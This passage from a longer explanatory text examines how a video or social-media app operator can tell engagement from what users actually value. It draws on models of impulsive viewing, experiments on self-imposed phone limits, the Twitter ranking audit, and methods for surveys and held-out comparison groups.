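expected length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected worth of using the app is negative, the user doesn't open it, and both the length and the worth of her use are zero. The operator can measure the length but not the worth.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The first phase then averages 5 items, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total of 2.5. The rest depends on p. The last row shows what happens if q also rises.

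| q | p | Items per session | Worth to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |

If an operator starts at p = 0.5 and tries more moreish clips, sessions lengthen from 6 items to 7.3, but Ruth loses almost everything she gained from the app. When p reaches about 0.714, sessions average 7.5 items and are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if an operator can change only how moreish its content is, the setting with the longest sessions always makes the app worth exactly nothing to the user. This would explain why some of an app's heaviest users suddenly quit.

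If the operator instead finds videos that hold Ruth's interest for longer, q rises to 0.9, sessions lengthen from 6 items to 11, and their worth rises from 1.5 to 4. The operator sees longer sessions in both cases, but Ruth is worse off in the first and better off in the second.

Session length also doesn't depend on what Ruth has given up to watch, provided she opens the app. On an idle Sunday her W might be 0.5. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.8, she still watches 7.3 items on average, but the session is now worth 3.8 to her.

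Moreishness isn't always bad, because the clips that keep people watching are often clips they enjoy. Suppose v rises with p as v = 1.5 + p, with W = 1 and q = 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.55 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6.2 and raises their worth from 2.5 to 4.0. Raising it further, to 0.87, lengthens them to 11.7 but cuts their worth to 0.16. The operator should therefore increase engagement only up to a point, but it can't find that point from session lengths.

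Engagement can mislead even when the impulsive self plays no part. Suppose the app cuts a repair lesson into more, shorter parts, so that Ruth needs 10 items worth 1.2 each instead of 5 worth 1.5 each. With W at 1, the session is worth 2 instead of 2.5, although it's twice as long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the longest sessions aren't the best ones, the content that produces them must either be more moreish than the best content or, as here, have a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, an operator that maximises engagement will serve its users nearly as well as one that could see what they wanted.

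### Evidence from outside the session

Increasing either p or q makes sessions longer, so session length can't be used to tell them apart. The operator had the same problem with automatic play, where competing explanations fitted the log equally well. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour that the impulsive self controls less, such as whether people open the app.

Suppose Ruth's neighbour Sam has less to do in the evenings, so his W is 0.8 and hers is 1. With v at 1.5, q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, both open the app and watch 6 items on average. If the operator raises p to 0.75, Ruth stays away, but a visit is still worth 1.1 to Sam, who now watches 8 items on average. Total viewing falls from 12 items to 8 and half the audience leaves, but the change can look like a success because the average session among people who open the app grows from 6 items to 8.

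How soon people return may be informative too. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, assume that people visit more often when what they watch is worth more to them than a fixed threshold, and less often when it's worth less. Interest also declines during long viewing sessions, which gives the operator a reason to suggest breaks. In such a model, an 11-item session is stronger evidence that Ruth valued what she watched if she returns the next evening than if she stays away for a week. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, also use a statistical model of when events happen, to separate utility from engagement. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, cites their work as an example of changing the target from engagement to "long-term returns".

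The operator can also learn from changes to the design. Take content with v = 3 and q = 0.8, and replace one item in ten with a suggestion to take a break. Assume that the suggestion takes as long as a video, is worth nothing, never pulls anybody on to the next item, and leaves their interest as it was. (W is still 1, and the lengths include the suggestions.)

| Moreishness of the videos | Items per session, without and with breaks | Worth, without and with breaks |
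|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 14 → 9.8 | 1 → 5.2 |
| p = 0.1 | 5.1 → 5.7 | 9.9 → 9.3 |

If videos are very hard to stop watching, adding breaks cuts use sharply and benefits viewers a lot. Otherwise, the breaks are a minor nuisance. A sharp fall in use after the operator introduces breaks is therefore a sign that people had been watching more than they wanted.

Automatic play can serve as a similar test. If turning it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. This inference depends on the designer being right about how automatic play affects people, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge data alone can't establish. They also suggest tracking how many people choose to add breaks to their feeds. If the number grows while the operator is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably bad for users.

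### Letting people limit themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on limits of this kind. In spring 2020 the researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and 1,938 people completed the study. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers measured the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

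In their terms, a person has a self-control problem if they use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Someone planning tomorrow's use, x, values it at u(x). When tomorrow comes, they choose as if that use were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of the temptation. People who expect this should be willing to limit their use in advance.

To find out whether they would, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it while away from the temptation. When the time ran out, the tool closed the app. Most people in the group could get more time only after a wait, or not at all.

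The researchers encouraged people to set limits but offered no reward. Still, 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, people with the tool used the six kinds of app for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without it. People with the tool were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

A separate random quarter of participants were offered a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 per hour not spent on the apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the bonus lasted, a fall of 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, they still used them 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered it, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that social media use is habit-forming, meaning that use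 now increases demand later.

Habit makes return visits weaker evidence of an app's worth, since Ruth may open the app tonight partly because she opened it last night. Many visits may also not be deliberate. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that over 70% of participants often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. Return visits are probably still better evidence than session length, but Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that a reflective self makes every decision to visit is too simple.

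Combining the two treatments in a model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes the limits removed, because each cut also weakens the habit. The bonus cut use by 56 minutes at first, with after-effects of 19 minutes and then 12. If the after-effects kept shrinking at that rate, they would add up to roughly 52 minutes. By this rough calculation, a permanent cut would grow to nearly twice its starting size, turning 22 minutes into about 42, compared with 48 in the fuller model.

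The 22-minute figure is more reliable because it comes directly from the randomised comparison. If habits work as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost some motivation.

An operator couldn't correct for this by cutting everyone's watch time by 31%, because the researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The share of use that is unwanted is also a poor guide to whether an app is worth having. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model with q at 0.8 and p at 0.7, about 32% of the items come after Ruth has had enough, but her session is worth 0.17 if v is 1.5 and 7.7 if v is 3. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, but cite estimates that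 a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

There are reasons to be careful with the results. People sometimes accept a commitment device, a tool for restricting their own later choices, because they think the experimenter wants them to or because they haven't thought about it much. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks and that those who used the limits most also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems. This seems a good answer to the worry about careless choices but a weaker one to the worry about pleasing the experimenter. The surveys also guided people to set limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal, and the researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. The participants weren't representative of American adults,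 the study took place early in the pandemic, and short-video feeds like Ruth's have become far more popular since.

### How far ahead a viewer has to plan

Ruth can also try to change what the feed offers her. If she refuses comedy often enough, the algorithm may learn to send repair lessons instead. Shirali works out how far ahead she would have to plan for refusing to be worthwhile.

In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to start a recommended item, and the impulsive self decides how long the run of viewing lasts. The algorithm is designed to produce long runs, and it infers what kind of user someone is from the items they start. Suppose a run of comedy lasts 10 clips and is worth 5 to Ruth, while a run of repair lessons lasts 5 clips and is worth 6. Most other users like comedy best, so the algorithm offers her comedy until her choices indicate that she differs from them.

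If she refuses the comedy, she gives up 5 now. Afterwards she gets repair lessons and gains 1 each time. She needs five later recommendations to break even, so her plan has to cover more than six, including the one she refuses. In general, she has to look further ahead than

worth of repair / (worth of repair − worth of comedy).

If comedy were worth 5.5 to her, the threshold would be 12. Steering is therefore hardest to justify when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. A user who doesn't look that far ahead will accept the comedy every time, and the algorithm will keep offering it. Shirali also calculates that a short-sighted user's regret, meaning the reward she loses by not planning further ahead, grows with every recommendation, while a far-sighted user loses a fixed amount once.

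Shirali then adds a small button that takes some effort to press and does nothing for the user except signal her lack of interest. Say that pressing it costs Ruth 0.5. Her best plan is now to accept just under half of the comedy runs and press the button whenever comedy appears. Half is the relevant share because half of a 10-clip run is 5 clips, which is what the algorithm gets from a run of repair lessons. Steering now costs her about 2.5 in comedy she turns down and 0.5 in effort. Three later recommendations are enough to recover that, so the threshold falls from six to four. The general formula is

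(worth of repair + cost of button − worth of comedy × length of repair run / length of comedy run) / (worth of repair − worth of comedy).

This theoretical result assumes two kinds of content, users who know what each kind is worth to them, and an algorithm that knows how each type of user behaves. If enough users share Ruth's tastes, she can steer the algorithm without planning this far ahead. The result still gives an operator a good reason to provide a "not interested" button and act on it. Steering also makes the log harder to interpret. If, to avoid the ten clips that follow, Ruth skips one she would have enjoyed, a model trained on her skips will infer that she disliked it. Shirali cites two studies with evidence that people do adjust their behaviour to influence their recommendations.

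### Is the reflective self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences, but don't argue for this at length. If the assumption is wrong, the worth column in the tables above measures the opinion of only one part of Ruth.

The experiment with limits gives the assumption some support. People who planned to use their phones less were willing to pay for help. They could abandon the limits permanently at any time, including at moments of temptation, but only about 4% did, which suggests that most stood by their plan. The limits and the bonus also had larger effects on people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down, and people in both groups reported that their screen time had moved closer to their ideal.

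The evidence that the plan was good for them is weaker. The bonus improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. The limits improved it by 0.04, which could have been chance. Neither had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The experiment covered only a few weeks of reduced use, so it doesn't rule out larger benefits later. But a person may sincerely want to use their phone less because they think they should, even if it would make little difference to their happiness.

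The reflective self can also misjudge its own behaviour. Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. People who were due to receive the bonus correctly predicted that its effect would outlast the payments, which implies they understood that their use was habit-forming. A far-sighted person who understood this would have cut down before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants made only about 12% of the early reduction that the researchers' model predicts for such a person. The planner who set the limits was therefore a less careful forecaster than Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes.

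Plans also go out of date. On Sunday Ruth may limit herself to 20 minutes a day, then spend Thursday in bed with flu, when her W is close to zero and another hour of comedy would do her good. If she overrides the limit, she is responding to something she didn't know on Sunday. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working and a favourite, more distracting singer while relaxing, where neither wish is a lapse in self-control. In the experiment, 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so for them there was no disagreement to settle.

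An operator can use the difference between the two selves without deciding which one is real. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a practical distinction between addictive and engaging features. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. It is engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more use. The distinction has legal consequences. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms, and thousands of similar cases are pending. For Ruth's app, the operator could ask her on Sunday whether she wants automatic play on during the week. Her answer would be better evidence about the feature than the extra minutes it produces, as long as she could change her mind.

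It is harder to say how easily she should be able to change the limit. If she can override it at once, it hardly restrains her, and if she can't override it at all, she may regret setting it and stop using the tool. One compromise is to make her wait. If the temptation passes within two minutes, a request for more time that she still stands behind two minutes later is better evidence of what she wants than an immediate tap. But some people who wanted to carry on will give up because waiting is a nuisance. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned delays of zero, two, five or twenty minutes to people with the limit tool, and are analysing the effects in separate work.

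## Comparing behaviour with what people say they want

When Ruth limits herself to 20 minutes a day, she tells the operator how much she wants to watch, but not which videos. The operator can also ask her about the videos. If she watched a clip to the end but says she would rather not see more like it, her answer casts doubt on the log as evidence that she wants such clips.

When an operator asks viewers whether they want more videos like the ones its ranking model picked, it also needs to ask about a baseline of videos the model did not pick, mixed with the others in random order. Suppose viewers say yes to 70% of the model's picks. Without the baseline, the operator can't tell whether they would have said yes to 70% of almost anything on the app. If viewers say yes to 68% of the baseline, ranking has added two percentage points. If they say yes to 75%, they are saying that ranking made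 their feed worse, even if it also made them watch for longer.

The result depends on the baseline. Comparing the ranked videos with the newest videos from channels Ruth follows shows what ranking adds to her own decisions about whom to follow. Videos drawn at random from the whole app are a much weaker baseline, and a model that beats them may still do a poor job.

### The Twitter audit of February 2023

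Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran this check on Twitter with the stronger kind of baseline. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The researchers recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had ranked for them, while covering the screen so they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

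Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the tweet's author was feeling, and how much the tweet made them feel each of these emotions, from "not at all" to "extremely". They said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue and, if so, which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the Left and the Right. They also gave a stated preference by answering "no", "indifferent" or "yes" to whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. In all, 806 people took part, some more than once, and they rated 1,730 pairs of timelines.

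| Average over participants | Newest first | Ranked by Twitter | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed (0 = not at all) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt (0 = not at all) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Partisanship (0 = moderate or not political, 2 = far left or far right) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
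| Reader wants tweets like this (−1 = no, 1 = yes) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The last column gives each difference in standard deviations across participants, so that questions with different scales can be compared. By that measure, Twitter's ranking had its largest effect on anger. For political tweets alone, the anger that authors expressed rose even more, by 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

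Readers felt more of all four emotions measured, including happiness and anger, when they saw ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether people come back.

Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. An analyst who knew only about the extra time would have inferred a clear preference for ranking.

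The audit's researchers did not record whether participants would have replied to or lingered on the tweets they rated, so they compared participants' answers with Twitter's predictions rather than with their actual behaviour towards those tweets. An operator that has both a log of people's behaviour and their answers can compare the two directly.

The newest-first timeline used as the baseline also partly reflects Twitter's earlier rankings, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked timeline has already shown them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. Some may have tired after so many questions, although the researchers dropped anyone who failed attention checks. To test whether participants were misjudging the tweets, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about authors' emotions and politics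 and got broadly similar results.

### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then built the timeline participants seemed to be asking for. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and took the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility.

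The political improvement came almost entirely from showing readers less from the other side, and the new timeline made no significant difference to how they felt about either side. It had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opponents. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them more of what they already believe. The researchers suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. By contrast, they cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it.

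The tilt may partly reflect how the researchers asked. People judged tweets one at a time, and someone who says no to each tweet from the other side may still want one or two in every twenty they see. There were also few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so polite tweets from opponents may have been rare.

The scoring was also coarse. Average scores above 0.5 mean that more than half of the answers were "yes", so for many people the tie-break probably decided which of the tweets they wanted made the final ten. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer gave people extra exposure to their own side. The researchers chose this rule by their own judgement of what makes a better timeline, without asking the participants whether they wanted it, and it affected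 only the choice between tweets that a participant had scored equally.

### Later evidence from X and Bluesky

The journal version of the audit appeared in 2025 (Milli, Carroll and colleagues), but its tweets date from February 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and before he renamed it X that July. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data to see which accounts gained from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the newest-first timelines of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked timelines of 179. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and how agitating the accounts' posts were. The audit therefore describes the ranking system at an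 unusual time, and a later audit could give different results.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is an imprecise measure of a feed's effects, since it depends mostly on other things, but the result does not support treating the extra engagement as a gain in welfare.

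The most recent of these experiments took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a press release about a study in *Nature*, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third ranked people who post constantly and posts likely to be toxic lower, and posts likely to lead to constructive discussion higher.

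The engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, users of the third feed reported in weekly surveys that they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. These reports are better evidence than opinions of a single post because people were judging a whole feed they had used for weeks. The engagement feed also made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so a log of those actions would not have shown the difference in enjoyment. The results may not generalise, because Bluesky's users lean left and eight weeks around an election are not typical.

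### Twenty young adults and an ideal news feed

Audits like these measure how far people's answers differ from their behaviour, but not why. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked Americans aged 18 to 24 about the reasons. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. Half the posts came from high-quality sources, such as established newspapers, fact-checkers and science journals, and half from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but had not interacted with such sources more in the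 first feed.

The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they interacted with a low-quality post and then gave its kind at most one coin. This definition is generous because even the most equal division of ten coins among eight posts leaves six posts with one coin each, so a person with no preference could qualify by liking a single low-quality post. Of the 38 people who met the other conditions, 34 had a gap by this definition. Kim and colleagues excluded the other four because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap. After further dropouts, 20 people remained.

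In an interview of about an hour, each participant chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts. Eleven of the 20 participants said accuracy or trustworthiness should guide the feed, nine mentioned learning something, and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by likes and shares than random orderings were. Participants blamed the difference on controversy, advertising revenue and a minority of very active users. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown a large number of them.

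These feeds were about as politically mixed as the ranking by likes and shares, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences need not produce echo chambers. The Twitter audit suggested the opposite. However, participants in Kim and colleagues' study were choosing for somebody else, from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced in advance, while an interviewer listened. People may recommend a more balanced mix of posts to others than they would choose for themselves.

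The study is most useful for showing how differently participants reasoned. Two tried to keep the imaginary user on the site as long as possible. Two others wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable, and they produced rankings similar to the engagement ranking. An operator could learn from the second pair that asking "do you want accurate news?" won't help people who can't tell which posts are accurate.

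The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers had already removed the people without a gap. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, finding four such people would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 44%. A small study like this helps an operator decide what to put in a large survey.

### What can go wrong with an answer

People who favour choices as evidence point out that survey respondents usually give up nothing by answering. The Twitter survey let participants say yes to every tweet. Dividing ten coins among kinds of post is more informative because a coin given to one kind can't go to another, but the coins are imaginary and no participant had to use the resulting feed.

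People also like to look good. When asked whether she wants more documentaries, Ruth may answer as the person she would like to be, or say what she expects the operator to approve of. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this by not labelling any posts as low-quality and by asking people to build a feed for somebody else, but the answers are then partly about what other people should see. An operator can collect answers anonymously, ask about particular clips and avoid words like "quality", though this probably won't remove the problem.

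Low response rates can do more damage than either. Suppose 8,000 of an app's viewers are content with their feed and 2,000 are not, and that 2% of the content viewers and 10% of the discontented ones answer a pop-up survey. The operator gets 160 content answers and 200 discontented ones, and concludes that 44% of viewers are content when 80% are. As with uneven exposure, weighting would correct the error if the operator knew each person's chance of answering. But while the operator can look up the probability that its model showed a video, it has to guess the probability that someone replied. If people answer because they are annoyed, and nothing else in the log reveals annoyance, the guess will be wrong.

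Paying people makes them more likely to take part in a study, but many still don't. In the experiment on X, a survey company approached 9,831 people who were, or might have been, active users, and about half of them completed the study.

How an operator asks people what they want can also change the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and others used a structured manual method. Each participant then compared the feed built from their answers with a baseline feed.

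| How people expressed their wishes | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured manual method | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview produced a statistically reliable preference for the new feed, but the manual method did not. An operator that had tried only the manual method might have concluded that people don't know what they want. Even after an interview, about three in ten people preferred the baseline.

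Finally, the platform may have shaped the opinions people give in a survey. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed gave more conservative answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people already using it, perhaps because they went on following the accounts they had found through it. If an operator asks people who have used its ranked feed which political posts they want, their answers will partly reflect that ranking. Answers from new users in their first days on an app are less affected, although other apps will have influenced them too.

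### Why Netflix moved from ratings to viewing

Netflix once relied heavily on stated preferences. In 2006, when it mainly posted DVDs, it offered the $1 million Netflix Prize to anyone who could predict subscribers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Netflix couldn't see what happened to a disc after it arrived, so ratings were an obvious target. Streaming gave it a record of what people watched and when they stopped. Gorman and Armstrong report that Netflix found revealed preferences more useful for its business objectives, and based its recommendations on engagement and eventually on retention (whether subscribers stay).

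That is a good reason for a subscription business to change its target, but it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. Somebody can honestly give a war documentary five stars and still put on a sitcom after work. The rating reflects how good they thought the film was, while their viewing reflects what suited them that evening, which is what Netflix needed to know every night.

The lesson also doesn't fully apply to Ruth's app. A Netflix subscriber who picks a two-hour film from a menu has seen some of the alternatives and made a decision. Ruth decides much less when a fifteen-second clip starts by itself, so the operator learns less about what she wants.

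### Which evidence deserves more weight

A behaviour log can be less accurate than a survey, even though it is usually much larger and so looks more authoritative. Suppose viewers are glad to have watched 60% of their comedy clips. The operator logs ten million clips, counts every finished clip as a welcome one, and gets 85%. It also asks viewers about 400 clips, and because people are a little polite, the expected result is 65%. Chance will typically move the survey's figure by 2 or 3 points and will hardly affect the log's, but the survey will still be about 5 points out and the log 25. Ten million more clips wouldn't reduce the log's error, which comes from the operator's assumption that people are glad to have watched every clip they finish.

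The log could also be more accurate than the survey. If viewers are embarrassed by their taste for comedy and admit to welcoming only 30% of the clips, the survey is off by 30 points. Neither kind of evidence is better in general, so the operator has to consider which is likely to have the larger error for the question at hand.

| Situation | Evidence that deserves more weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
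| Ruth types a channel's name into the search box | Behaviour | She took some trouble, and the feed did not prompt her |
| The next clip starts by itself | Answers | Carrying on takes no decision |
| She writes an angry reply, or clicks repeatedly because she can't find something | Answers | The log counts her irritation as interest |
| The question has a respectable answer, such as "Do you want more documentaries?" | Behaviour, if the app has offered her good documentaries | Saying yes is free and flattering |
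| The app has never shown her choral singing | Answers, followed by a trial | There is no behaviour to consult |
| She has known both options for years and picks between them weekly | Behaviour | She has had time to learn which she likes |

Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment in which researchers compared clicks on links with people's ratings and found that users clicked more when they were having trouble finding information, which the researchers called negative engagement. A system designed to increase clicks would have made searching harder. The ratings revealed the problem because they let people express dissatisfaction, which clicks did not.

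When the answers and the behaviour still conflict, the operator can give people what they asked for and see whether they keep it. If Ruth says she wants more repair lessons, the app could double their number for two weeks, with a button to change back. If she watches them and leaves the setting alone, her answer is better supported, because she has spent her own time on the lessons. If she changes back after three days, she may have given her original answer to look like a keen mechanic, or the lessons may have been poor. Asking her a short question when she presses the button would help to show which. The conflict between her Sunday plan and her evening viewing needs the same care, since a survey mostly records what people want when they stop to reflect.

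### A survey large enough to use

Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, which is a large part of why engagement remains the usual target. An operator that wants to use them has to plan for enough answers, starting with the decision that the answers will affect. Suppose it will replace its ranking model if viewers want the model's picks less often than the baseline by 5 percentage points or more. A standard rule, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, is

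answers needed for each kind of video = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share of yes answers. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.05, this gives 1,600 answers about the model's picks and 1,600 about the baseline. To detect a difference of 2 points, the operator would need 10,000 of each.

Asking each person about both kinds, as the Twitter audit did, requires a much smaller survey. Some people say yes to nearly everything and others to nearly nothing, but these habits cancel out when the operator compares each person's answers about one kind with their answers about the other. If each viewer rates five videos of each kind, 320 viewers are enough. This is a cautious figure unless the model suits some viewers far better than others.

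Suppose instead that one group rates the model's picks and another rates the baseline. Five answers from one person contain less information than five answers from five people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the operator needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2, times as many answers, which means 704 people in each group and 1,408 in all.

The operator should choose people to survey at random from everyone with an account, including those who have recently stopped opening the app, because unhappy viewers who have left don't appear in the log. It should also pick each person's videos at random from those the model showed them and record the probability of picking each one. If it asks only about videos that people finished, it will miss the ones they hated and stopped watching.

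If one person in twenty replies, getting 320 completed surveys takes 6,400 invitations. Getting 320 from each of six kinds of viewer, so that each has a separate result, takes 38,400. Sending more invitations reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to who replies. To estimate that second error, the operator can draw a random sample of the people who ignored the survey, pay them properly to answer, and compare the two sets of results. If the results differ widely, the operator should rely on the paid sample, weighted to represent everyone who didn't reply, even though it is smaller.

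Before the main survey, the operator can test two reasonable wordings of the question, such as "Do you want more videos like this?" and "Are you glad you watched this?", by giving each to a random half of a small group. If the answers rank the two kinds of video differently, the operator has to decide which question it means to ask before it collects thousands of answers. Ten questions in one sitting is probably near the limit for people who are not getting $10, and the order should be random so that tiredness affects both kinds of video equally.

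The 3,200 answers from such a survey are enough to determine whether the model beats the baseline, but not what each of a million viewers wants. To estimate that, the operator has to train another model on the answers to predict what people who weren't asked would say, and it could then include those predictions in the ranking formula. The number of answers needed depends on how varied the viewers and videos are, and no simple rule gives it in advance. The operator can train on a quarter, a half and then all of its answers, testing each version on people left out of the training. If the predictions are still improving noticeably at the last step, it needs more answers. If they have stopped improving but are no better than predictions from watch time alone, more answers to the same question are unlikely to help, and the operator should reconsider what it asked.

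## Checking whether the system changed what people want

Suppose the log and the surveys agree. In January, 20% of the clips people choose on Ruth's app are outrage clips, which are made to get viewers angry at somebody. By July the share is 35%, and most viewers tell the operator they want these clips. People may have grown angrier for reasons of their own, or six months of the feed may have made them angrier, so the operator can't yet conclude that its model has learned what people enjoy.

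Ashton and Franklin warn that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its training target. The table gives an extreme version of each explanation. Each percentage is the share of people who would pick an outrage clip from a varied menu chosen without the ranking model.

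| Explanation | January | July | July, if they had never used the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned what people already liked | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| People changed for other reasons | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| The feed changed people | 20% | 35% | 20% |

All three explanations could produce the same log. If 35% of people liked outrage clips all along, for example, the January model may have shown the clips to the wrong viewers. Surveying people in July doesn't help, because the July figure is the same in every row. Correcting the log for exposure could rule out the first explanation by estimating what people would have picked from a varied selection in January. It couldn't distinguish the other two, which differ only in the last column, because nobody in the log spent those six months without the ranked feed.

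### A held-out group and a neutral menu

To fill in the last column, the operator needs a group of people who don't use the ranked feed and who differ from everyone else only by chance. It can pick 2,000 new accounts at random and give them a feed that the model doesn't rank, such as the newest videos from channels they follow. Another 2,000 random new accounts get the ranked feed.

At the start and again after six months, the operator shows everyone in both groups the same neutral menu. It might offer ten clips on ten subjects, one of them an outrage clip, in random order and with nothing playing automatically. The clips in the second menu have to be new, and its outrage clip may happen to be unusually good. Since both groups see that clip, this raises the share of people choosing it in each group and mostly cancels out when the groups are compared.

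| Share picking the outrage clip | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Held-out group | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

The held-out group's 4 points are the change that would have happened without the ranked feed, perhaps because of an election or a fashion for angry clips. The difference-in-differences method subtracts them from 15, which leaves 11 points attributable to the feed. Without a held-out group, an operator would have attributed either all 15 points or none to the feed.

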